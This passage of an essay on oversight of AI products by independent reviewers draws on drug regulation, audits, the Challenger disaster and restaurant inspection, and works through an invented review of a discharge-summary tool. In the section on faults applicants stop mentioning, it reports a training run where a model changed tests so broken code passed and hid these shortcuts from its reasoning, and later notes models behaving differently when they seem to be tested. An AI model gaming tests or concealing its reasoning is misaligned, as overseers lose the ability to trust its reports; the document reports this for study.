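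The October review shows that a tester can be critical under a threat of veto. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A captured tester would probably not have published either criticism.

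Earlier in the year, METR had also combined criticism with help. It said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. After learning what Anthropic planned to change, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could therefore see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded.

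Gyges (2026) questions METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. People in the field add that the field is small and that former laboratory employees are well suited to the work.

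These ties don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nobody has shown that they changed a conclusion. They do justify disclosure and a rule against assessing a company to which one has close personal ties. The objection about authority is harder to answer. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which should make it harder for the company to show only favourable results. But Anthropic granted that access and can presumably withdraw it.

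The redactions also limit what readers can check. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know what is missing but can't judge the reasoning. A House of Commons committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined. On 4 December the committee's chair asked again for a confidential copy and gave the company a week to reply (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Confidential disclosure seems a fair compromise, provided the committee can keep the report secret and has advisers who can understand the evidence.

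### OpenAI's dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives the researchers' very different account.

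Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

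OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may need to dismiss someone who leaks a dangerous secret, even to a trusted tester. But the researchers also fear that the company's statements about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, reviewers could lose private warnings like those mine inspectors got from safety directors.

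An agreement between a tester and a company could reduce the risk of such disputes. It could name the staff who may speak to the tester, list the few subjects they must not discuss, and let the tester say publicly if the company has punished someone for an authorised conversation.

### Separating advice from the decision

The simplest safeguard is to have one team advise the applicant and another decide whether the system passes. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a similar separation in formal hearings, where staff who investigated or prosecuted a case may not help decide it, except as witnesses or counsel in public proceedings. Congress exempted applications for a first licence from this rule, presumably because those decisions depend heavily on the technical staff who know the application.

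The exemption suggests a drawback to having someone other than the adviser make the decision. The X-ray company's adviser may know that the company's first repair failed, that nearly all the new images came from one hospital, and that the engineers can't explain some remaining errors. A new decider won't know any of this and may design a weaker retest.

In the earlier illustration, 4.8 of the 100 systems had only narrow fixes, and a fresh retest let through 20% of them, or 0.96. Suppose an adviser's inside knowledge would produce a better retest that let through only 10%, or 0.48. If that adviser also made the decision and excused a quarter of the 4.32 systems that failed, another 1.08 would get through, for a total of 1.56. On these invented figures, keeping the adviser out of the decision is safer if the adviser would excuse more than one failure in nine.

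Most of the loss is avoidable. Before the retest, the adviser could give the decider a written record of the advice, the failed repairs and the suspected weak spots, without recommending a verdict. The decider could also question the adviser and keep a note of the conversation on file. The decider will still miss some of what the adviser knows, since people don't write down every doubt. Separation also takes more staff, a serious problem for a small institute where only a few people understand a particular kind of model. Such an institute could borrow a decider from another agency for the most dangerous systems.

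Rotation has a similar drawback. A new reviewer has fewer friendships to protect but also knows less about the product. Since nursing homes responded to an inspector's style only where they had a continuing relationship with the inspector, it makes sense to rotate deciders often and let advisers stay longer.

### Payment, publication and rechecks

Pooled payment would suit commercial AI testing. Developers would pay a fee into a fund, and a public body would assign a qualified tester and pay it regardless of the verdict. That body would also have to guarantee the tester's access, because a developer that can't choose its tester may still withhold information from it. Random assignment will be difficult at first because so few firms can test the most capable models, but even a draw between two qualified firms would stop the developer from choosing the friendlier one.

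Publishing the advice after the decision would let outsiders compare what the reviewer asked for with what it accepted. In the aducanumab case, complete records of the meetings would have settled some of the arguments about Biogen's influence. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that other experts need to see the evidence behind a judgement as well as the judgement itself, because the science of whether AI systems might escape human control is so young that testers have no settled methods. But reviewers can't publish working jailbreaks or unused test cases, and applicants may ask fewer frank questions if they expect rivals to read them. Publishing after a delay, with dangerous details removed, would reduce both problems.

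Rechecks can expose a lenient reviewer whatever the cause of the leniency, but they deter false passes only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. Suppose another team rechecks 20% of approvals at random and detects 80% of the false passes it rechecks. A testing firm then has a 16% chance of being caught each time it gives a false pass. If a false pass would bring the firm £50,000 of repeat business, the penalty has to exceed £50,000 / 0.16, or £312,500. Losing its accreditation might cost a busy firm that much. A small firm that plans to leave the market would lose less, so the team would need to recheck its approvals more often.

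### A seat for outsiders

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that responsive regulation makes capture easier, because repeated dealings and discretion help inspectors and firms cooperate against the public as well as for it. Their solution in *Responsive Regulation* is tripartism, which gives a public-interest group a formal role in the process. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, has a seat in negotiations with the firm, and can take the firm to court on the same terms as the regulator. Other groups can compete to replace it, which gives it a reason to do the job well.

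In the X-ray review, a patients' organisation with its own radiologist could ask why 15 missed lungs were acceptable, so a company could no longer win a concession by persuading one friendly official. The organisation would need money for experts, and a hostile one could make every negotiation so adversarial that the company stopped admitting faults. For a frontier model, the organisation's members would also need security clearance or a restricted version of the evidence.

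A regulator's choice of which group to consult can determine the advice it receives. During the aducanumab review, the Alzheimer's Association, which had accepted donations from Biogen, campaigned for approval, while the consumer group Public Citizen opposed it. Both could claim to speak for patients. A regulator should therefore offer seats to groups that disagree and require each to disclose its funding.

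## Keeping the standard from slipping

A standard can fall even when the reviewer is independent and nobody is trying to lower it. A well-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints of its two booster rockets, but in the cold one joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through it.

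### Exceptions that become normal

Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters, although the design allowed for no damage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a repeated sequence in which engineers noticed damage, formally recorded it as a possible danger, studied it and accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When they next found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to see departures from their organisation's standards as normal.

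The engineers also tried repairs. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, these seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. But a safe return was a weak test, since a ring could burn badly and still hold. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, cited a flight on which gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that nobody had designed the ring to burn, so the damage showed that officials did not understand the joint.

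In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings. The manager responsible waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's. The evening before that launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. They could not prove that it was unsafe, and their managers overruled them after NASA objected. The people who wanted to fly should have had to prove that it was safe, but by then the burden of proof was on the engineers.

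Better evidence was available before Challenger took off at 36°F. Of 21 earlier launches at 61°F or warmer, four had damaged the rings, while every colder launch had damaged them. The engineers had concentrated on the flights with damage, which hid the pattern.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's finding that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because analysis and successful flights had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. If she is right, choosing more honest reviewers would not have solved the problem.

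This kind of drift looks more obvious in hindsight than it did at the time. Organisations accept many small departures from their rules without disaster, and some rules are too strict. But repeated waivers lower the standard without anyone having to defend the new one. If experience shows that a requirement is unnecessary, the reviewer should change it openly for every applicant and give the evidence.

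Bio-creep, the slow decline of a product through small approved updates, works in the same way. If the reviewer accepts any update to the X-ray tool that misses no more than two additional cases per 100 compared with the previous version, a tool that caught 94 of 100 collapsed lungs at first could catch only 84 after five updates. OpenAI's apparent rule that a new model be no less safe than the last would have the same weakness if the company treated small declines as ties.

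The warning signs that a standard is slipping are repeated waivers of one requirement and reports that compare a system only with its previous version. A reviewer should also compare every version with the original standard, and could limit how many times it waives a requirement. For example, a third request to waive the same requirement might go to a different official, who would have to enforce the requirement or publish a new one.

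### Approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to decide on their applications by set dates. The deadlines were meant to speed up reviews, which had often taken two years or more while patients waited. An official who has run out of time can still turn a drug down, but may find it easier to approve one that seems good enough.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals had become concentrated in the weeks before review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with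 a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff said the study contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and his co-authors published corrections but maintained that approvals near the deadline carried more risk. Their original ratios are therefore best treated as rough. In 2012, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter and a different group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

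Neither study proves that haste caused the problems, because drugs that are difficult to assess take longer to review, so they are more likely to be undecided as the deadline approaches, and they may also be more dangerous. The bunching is strong evidence that deadlines change when officials approve drugs. The evidence that deadlines make those approvals worse is weaker, but it is good enough reason for an AI reviewer to plan for that risk.

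Such a reviewer will probably have much less time than the FDA. The US executive order gives officials up to 30 days with a frontier model, and a law that let them refuse one would also need a rule for missed deadlines. If a missed deadline counted as approval, an understaffed reviewer would pass models by default. If it counted as refusal, officials could block a model indefinitely without explaining why. A better rule would require a decision by the deadline but allow an extension when the reviewer names a missing piece of evidence, with the reviewer publishing how often it grants one.

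A cluster of approvals in the last few days is a reason to look more closely, but it may only show that officials work to deadlines. The reviewer should check whether systems approved late go on to have more faults than those approved early. To find out sooner, it can have another team retest a random sample from both groups.

### Conditions that companies don't meet

The FDA has granted conditional approvals on a large scale since 1992 through its accelerated approval programme. It approves some drugs for serious illnesses based on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real.

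Approval weakens the company's reason to hurry, because it can already sell the drug and a bad result could end those sales. Recruiting patients can also become harder, since those who can get the drug from their doctor may not want to risk receiving a placebo.

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of these, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent over $18 billion on 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may work well, but the programmes paid for them without knowing whether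 they did.

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined approvals from 2012 to 2021 and found more delay than the inspector general did. According to HCPLive, 54 of the 100 trials that were complete or due by September 2021 were late. The inspector general's figure is lower because it covers only unfinished trials, many of which were not yet due. Half of the late trials did finish, typically about a year after the deadline.

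*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives a more favourable count. Of 30 approvals that had waited more than 3.2 years for confirmation, it classed 22 as on time, but 12 of those were on time only because the schedule had changed. By the original dates, 10 were on time. Revising a date may be reasonable when a trial meets unexpected trouble, but a regulator that measures lateness only against revised dates can hide its own leniency.

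Some completed trials show no benefit. Liu and colleagues studied 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The ASCO Post's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years* reports that 43% had been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality within five years. Another 41% had not, and the rest had no results yet, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024).

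*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) reports that 22% of the 46 uses had lost their approval and 15% were still in trials. That leaves 29 uses, and only 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, so at least nine remained approved without having shown one.

The FDA can accept other evidence. Maestro Database notes that 29 of 48 conversions to regular approval relied on surrogate measures. Relying on these is sometimes reasonable, since a long delay in a tumour's growth may matter to a patient even if it doesn't extend life. But companies received early approval because they promised to replace indirect evidence with something better, and many supplied more indirect evidence instead.

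Withdrawing a drug's approval after a failed trial has often been slow. For drugs other than cancer treatments, *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found that nine of 86 confirmatory trials had failed to show that the drug worked. Of the eight uses affected, only one lost its approval because of a failed trial, more than 11 years after the FDA had granted it. Three others earned regular approval through different trials. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 and stayed on the market until 2023.

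Delay is a warning about the product. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that drugs with little benefit or known safety concerns at first approval took longer to get regular approval. A company with an excellent drug has good reason to prove it quickly. A reviewer of an AI system could likewise treat a missed repair date as a reason to test sooner, since the company may have learned that its repair isn't working.

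Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report progress every six months, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The law also made it quicker to withdraw a drug when the company does not keep its commitments, Medical Xpress (2024) reported.

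Starting the trial first is probably the most useful of these changes, because the company begins recruiting while it still needs the approval. It is too early to know how much the reform has helped. Withdrawals had already become faster before the new law, and half of those the inspector general counted had happened since January 2021. In January 2025 the inspector general still described the confirmatory trial as a safeguard "limited in execution", according to Pharmacy Times (2025).

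If a hospital wants to use the X-ray tool while the company repairs it, the reviewer could require two things before granting conditional approval: signed agreements with hospitals that will supply images from portable machines, and the first 500 of those images. The approval should then expire on a fixed date unless the tool passes a fresh retest, as it does for defence contractors. Each year the reviewer should publish how many conditions companies met by the original deadlines.

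### Scores just above the pass mark

Even if reviewers refuse every system that falls short, the pass mark itself can slip, as it can in restaurant inspection. In many American cities, inspectors turn a hygiene score into a letter grade that the restaurant must display at its entrance. New York inspectors add points for each violation, and a restaurant with 13 points or fewer receives an A. An owner with 14 points may lose customers over one point and will probably complain to the inspector.

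*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined how restaurant hygiene grades work in practice. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant received an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade. In New York, scores bunched just inside the limit for an A after the city introduced grades in 2010. A good score there also barely predicted how clean the restaurant would be later, and Ho found no discernible fall in foodborne illness. Disputes about grades took inspectors' time away from places with greater health hazards.

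In a much more encouraging earlier study of Los Angeles, Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that grade cards had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%. Ho and two co-authors later argued that much of the apparent benefit came from the end of a salmonella outbreak in southern California. Grades may still help some diners, but the evidence that they prevent illness is weaker than it once looked.

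An AI reviewer with a pass mark will face a stronger version of the restaurant owner's complaint. If refusal blocks a product launch, the company will contest every doubtful test case. The reviewer may find it easiest to pass a few of them, and will hear no complaint from people the system might harm two years later. A severe penalty can therefore make reviewers more lenient, much as broadcasting regulators hesitate to take a station off the air.

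Reviewers can also become too strict. People hear about patients killed by an approved drug, but rarely about patients who died waiting for a drug that the regulator refused. After a scandal, an agency may keep adding requirements that save nobody. Whether a reviewer drifts toward leniency or strictness probably depends on which mistake brings it more trouble, so it should publish its delays and refusals of sound systems as well as faults in the systems it approved.

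Bunching just above the pass mark is fairly easy to detect. Suppose the pass mark for X-ray tools is 90 out of 100. If 40 applicants score 90 or 91 and only five score 88 or 89, someone should find out why. The reviewer may have been generous, or companies may have improved their tools until they reached 90 and then stopped. A second team could score the same answers without knowing the original totals. If the second team's scores match, the companies earned their passes, though the reviewer might still want to raise the pass mark.

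Two changes would reduce the temptation. The people who mark each answer shouldn't know the running total or how close the applicant is to passing. There should also be an outcome between full approval and refusal, such as permission to use the tool only on images from fixed machines. Reviewers would then have less reason to turn an 89 into a 90, because falling short no longer has to mean refusal.

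### Inspectors who check each other

King County in Washington State, which includes Seattle, tried to make its food safety inspections more consistent. Ho and Elias (2016), in *Government Under Review*, describe a randomised trial that began there in 2014. They assigned half of the inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, this half spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, but each recorded violations independently.

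The inspectors saw the same kitchens together and still disagreed nearly 60% of the time. Some disagreements must have been minor, but a restaurant's result evidently depended partly on which inspector visited. The county used the disagreements to find the rules that caused the most confusion, then trained inspectors on those rules.

Ho's later law review article on the trial analysed over 28,000 inspections that staff carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to record 17% to 19% more violations, and differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. Because the county assigned staff at random, this is good evidence that peer review changed how they worked. The trial did not measure illness, so it can't show whether the extra violations were the important ones. The county made peer review a regular practice.

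AI reviewers could copy this with little effort. Two testers would judge the same 200 chatbot answers separately, then discuss the ones they disagreed on. The hardest cases could become examples in the written guidance. If one tester passes a medical answer that omits a drug's dangerous side effect and the other fails it, the applicant deserves to know which view the reviewer will take next time.

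Agreement doesn't guarantee a high standard, though. The engineers and managers in Vaughan's account largely agreed for years, and testers who train together may become lenient together. To detect this, a reviewer could keep a set of old cases and mix some into each year's work, with names and dates removed. If testers in 2030 pass answers that their predecessors failed in 2027, the standard has fallen, or the reviewer has changed its mind about what should pass and should say so. An outside tester could mark the same cases, in case the reviewer's own staff remember them.

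### Faults that applicants stop mentioning

When reviewers reuse a test, applicants can learn its cases, as the earlier simulations showed. Applicants can also learn which admissions count against them. A company that reports a weakness and then fails the review because of it may describe its next product more guardedly.

Google saw a similar pattern in a model it was training. A model can earn a high score through a shortcut, such as changing a test so that broken code passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

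*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, so it was probably taking more shortcuts while writing about them less. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to write about shortcuts less. The run was small, and Google did not use it to build any product.

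The result is an analogy for what applicants might do, not evidence of what they do. Training automatically and repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters towards whatever scores better, which can produce silence without any intention to hide. A company sees only a few verdicts, and its staff may be honest, have a legal duty to report faults or fear a lawsuit if they conceal one. The 36.4% therefore can't be used to estimate how many companies would hide a fault. The result illustrates how penalising a visible sign of a problem can make the sign less reliable without removing the problem.

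A reviewer can check whether applicants are still finding and disclosing faults by comparing their reports with what outside testers and users find. If a company's own reports fall from 20 a year to 8 and outsiders also find fewer faults, the product may have improved. If outsiders find as many as before, the company may have become less open or worse at finding faults.

Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative. A reviewer could similarly protect frank conversations with its advisers. For example, if the X-ray company's engineers admitted that they don't trust the tool on patients with chest drains, the adviser would tell the decider, who would add such images to the retest but not count the admission as a failure. If the tool then read those images properly, the only consequence of being frank would be a slightly longer test.

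## A review that both helps and refuses, worked through on one system

The safeguards described so far come from drug regulators, auditors, software teams and others, and a reviewer has to fit them into one procedure. In an invented example, a young company sells a tool that reads the notes hospital staff make before a patient goes home and condenses them into a one-page summary for the family doctor. Hospital doctors now write these summaries. A health service that discharges 1,000 patients a day from its 20 hospitals wants to use the tool, but its review office can refuse it.

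### Before the test

The office first publishes its standard, which is that fewer than 1% of summaries may contain a severe error. It can set this standard itself because doctors know what a dangerous discharge summary looks like. Where few outsiders know what to ask for, it makes sense to let the company propose a standard instead. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's frontier AI law works roughly this way. Companies design their own risk practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims.

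The office still has to define a severe error. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines two kinds of error. An omission leaves out information in the source that safe care depends on, and a hallucination adds clinical information that the source doesn't support. The researchers did not estimate how often either occurred, because such errors are hard to label reliably. The office therefore publishes 30 worked examples with its bar. It counts an error as severe only if a family doctor who relied on the summary could seriously harm the patient.

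Hardly any tool would pass if the office counted every mistake, although that would be simpler. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, 25 AI-written German summaries averaged 2.84 mistakes each. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found invented and missing information in summaries of 100 emergency visits, but the average error had a low potential for harm. A few errors can still be dangerous when the average is low, so the office counts those separately.

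Next, the office lists the two faults that always block release: a severe error rate of 1% or more, and any summary that contains another patient's details. The company can repair clumsy wording and minor omissions after release. A longer list would protect patients from more faults but would also block useful tools over minor ones. The office writes the list before testing because afterwards the company would argue that its own faults should not block release.

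The office advises companies before they take the test. Advising only those that fail could save staff time, but two days of early advice are a small burden compared with a failed test. An adviser, who never shows the company any test cases, reads its plans and notices that it has practised on notes from only one hospital, so the company obtains notes from four more.

### Nine severe errors in 600

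The office must decide whether to test the tool alone or together with the doctors who will check its work. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested a real tool alone at a Dutch hospital, although clinicians have to review and edit its drafts in ordinary use. Two clinicians read each of 292 AI summaries and the doctor's version of the same case, without knowing which was which. Both trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the doctors'. They rejected nine of the AI summaries, or 3.1%. A clinician may distrust a summary that has no severe error, so the 3.1% doesn't show whether the Dutch tool would meet the 1% limit.

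The office tests the tool's summaries before doctors edit them, using 600 sets of notes from all 20 hospitals. Two clinicians mark each summary. Including the doctors' edits would be closer to real use, but the office leaves them out because doctors may check less carefully once they trust a tool, as the MHRA warned about TORTUS.

The tool can make at most one severe error and still pass, but it makes nine. In each case, it lists a medicine that doctors had stopped or changed shortly before the patient went home. The errors involve six different medicines.

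A tool exactly at the 1% limit would make nine or more severe errors in about 15% of such tests, so the result doesn't prove that this tool is over the limit. The company has to show that the tool is safe enough, so the office doesn't need that proof.

The office gives the company all nine cases, with patients' details removed, rather than describing the pattern and keeping the cases for another test. Engineers can learn much more from the cases than from a description, and the hospitals can supply new cases because they produce 1,000 new sets of notes a day. The office then retires all 600 test cases. A reviewer with few cases might have to share only the pattern.

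The office files its findings before discussing them with the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a developer may dispute a finding or push to narrow its scope, and that even a well-defined repair process can fall short if nobody has recorded the original risk accurately. The point is sound, although Desai's firm sells AI assurance and benefits from demand for careful assessments. The company may correct a factual mistake, such as a note the markers misread, and the office keeps the original finding beside the correction.

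### Why the company gets three attempts

At a true rate of 1%, a test of 600 summaries contains six severe errors on average. The Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing a particular number of rare, independent events. For at most one error, it gives:

e^(−6) × (1 + 6) ≈ 0.00248 × 7 ≈ 0.0174

A tool exactly at the limit therefore has about a 1.7% chance of passing one test. Over three independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is:

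1 − (1 − 0.0174)³ ≈ 0.051

The tool's chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 5.1%. Over ten attempts it would be 16%, and with no limit the tool would eventually pass. The office accepts a risk of about 5%, so it allows three attempts, including the first test. A company that fails all three has to wait a year and return with a substantially different tool.

Good tools often fail under this rule. A tool with a true rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, would have only a 66% chance of passing a single test, though it would have a 96% chance of passing within three attempts. A larger test would be fairer. If the office marked 1,200 summaries and allowed five severe errors, the same tool would have a 96% chance of passing the first time, while a tool at the limit would have only a 2% chance. The smaller test makes sense when most first applications have obvious faults, because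 the office can find them with half the marking.

The calculation also assumes that the markers notice every severe error. If they caught only 80%, a tool at the limit would have a 4.8% chance of passing each test. Two markers who each caught 80% independently would together catch 96%, which lowers the chance to 2.1%.

### A narrow fix and a real one

The company first tries to repair the tool by telling it to double-check the six medicines in the findings. Suppose this lowers the true rate from 1.5% to 1%. The old test would probably find no errors. A team that took no part in the advice gives the tool 600 new sets of notes and finds five severe errors, all involving other medicines.

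The office now has to decide whether this company deserves more advice. Its engineers hand over their record of changes and admit that they treated the findings as a list of medicines to fix. That looks like inexperience, so the adviser explains the problem again and suggests taking the medicine list directly from the pharmacy's discharge record. The language model would then no longer have to work out which medicines are current.

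*Automated generation of discharge summaries* proposes a similar repair. The model got the patient's age wrong in a third of the summaries, so the researchers suggest calculating the age beforehand and giving it to the model. Both are real fixes because they remove the step that went wrong. Suppose the second repair lowers the tool's true rate to 0.1%, so that it has an 88% chance of passing. The third test finds one severe error, and the tool passes.

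One error in 600 is still compatible with a true error rate of about 0.8%, so the decider first approves the tool for three hospitals for two months. Opening it to all 20 would help more doctors sooner, but some hospitals may keep their pharmacy records differently. The approval names the exact version of the tool and the records it reads, and it lapses if the company changes either without telling the office. The decider also sets a date for repairing minor faults.

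After release, the office marks 200 random summaries a month. If the severe error rate returned to 1.5%, the sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one severe error. Even at a rate of 0.1%, about 18% of monthly samples would contain one, so the office responds to a single severe error by marking a larger sample. If it finds two in a month, it suspends the tool while it investigates.

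The office should also watch for signs that its own procedure is failing:

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Publish the bar | Markers often disagree about which errors are severe |
| Sort the faults | Officials take a fault off the blocking list after a tool fails |
| Advise | Companies expect the adviser to design their product |
| Test | Users report severe errors of a kind the test never found |
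| Report findings | Companies return with changes unrelated to the fault |
| Allow repair | Tools pass the old cases and fail new ones |
| Retest | Tools do much worse in monthly samples than in the retest |
| Decide | The decider never disagrees with the adviser |
| Follow up | Repair dates pass and the office does nothing |

### The same tool under two other regimes

Suppose each test and its report take three weeks, the first repair takes four weeks and the second takes six. The combined review then lasts 19 weeks. The other regimes start with the same tool and the same nine errors.

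| Regime | Likely result | Severe errors a day if all 20 hospitals use the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Help and refusal combined | Approval after 19 weeks, at a true rate of 0.1% | 1 |
| Pass-fail gatekeeping | Refusal, and perhaps no usable tool | None from the tool |
| Coaching without power to refuse | Possible launch after 7 weeks, at a true rate of 1% | 10 |

Pass-fail gatekeeping protects patients from this tool very well. If the company submitted it three times unchanged, it would have less than a 0.4% chance of getting through. But the company learns only that the tool failed. An experienced company might find the fault itself, and the health service would then get the same repaired tool with less work. This company is more likely to guess wrong, or to sell the tool to a hospital that doesn't test it.

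With coaching alone, the result depends on when the company chooses to launch. A careful company would wait for the second repair, and patients would be as safe as under the combined review. A company short of money might launch after the first repair, 12 weeks before the combined review would have approved the tool. In those 12 weeks the tool would write 84,000 summaries, about 840 of them with severe errors. If it saved doctors five minutes per summary, they would gain 7,000 hours, or about eight hours for each severe error. Doctors make severe errors too, so some of the 840 would have happened anyway.

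The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a proposal with a similar weakness, which would require CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute observes that the testing centre's capacity limits how strong such a requirement can be.

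### When to lean towards refusal or help

Reviewers should decide how much help to give based mainly on what the applicant doesn't know, and how strict to make the test based on how much harm a faulty system could do. A beginner with a dangerous product should therefore get plenty of advice and face a very strict test.

A reviewer should lean towards refusal when harm would be irreversible or widespread. If the company's next product set insulin doses without a doctor's approval, the office might allow no severe errors in 600 cases and only one retest. A tool at the 1% limit would then have a 0.25% chance of passing each test. For a model that could help someone carry out a mass attack, an average error rate is the wrong measure, because one success may be too many. The reviewer should keep refusing it until skilled testers with plenty of time can't get dangerous help from it.

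Reviewers also have reason to refuse when faults are hard to detect. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that researchers at the non-profit Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but like the signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests, they are a reason to put less trust in a good score.

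The third reason is that the applicant is evasive. It may, for example, withhold records, change the system during a test, or keep returning with narrow fixes after a clear explanation. Detailed advice mostly teaches such an applicant how to pass. The reviewer should still tell it what it failed, but ask for evidence before spending more time on repairs.

Helping an applicant fix a system makes most sense when the harm is reversible, repairs are easy to check and the applicant is inexperienced. The discharge tool largely meets these conditions. A family doctor who sees a puzzling prescription can call the hospital, the next day's notes will show whether a repair works, and the company is new to medicine. But some patients will take the wrong medicine before anyone calls, so the office keeps its power to refuse. When these factors conflict, severe harm should count for more than an applicant's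 good intentions.

### Grades instead of pass or fail

Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* describes a more detailed kind of verdict, the AI Solutions Quality Index. Testers grade a system from A to E on each of about fifteen qualities, and the buyer decides which grades are good enough. There is no overall score, so a discharge tool's good writing could not offset errors in the medicines it lists.

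Separate grades can also show engineers what to fix. Resaro tested a legal research assistant that stayed close to the sources it found but often missed the most relevant ones. With only a single accuracy score, engineers might have worked on the writing when the search was at fault. In another case, the interior ministry of a German state used twelve grades to decide whether to launch a chatbot about crime statistics weeks before an election. Resaro reports that the chatbot has since performed as expected, but gives no figures. The firm developed the index and sells testing, so independent results would be more convincing.

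Each grade needs a consequence, or an official under pressure can treat a D as nearly a C. The review office could grade readability, minor omissions and the handling of badly written notes. An A or B would allow release, and a C would allow it with a deadline for repairs. A D would block release until the tool passed a new test, and an E would also require the company to explain the cause of the failure before trying again.

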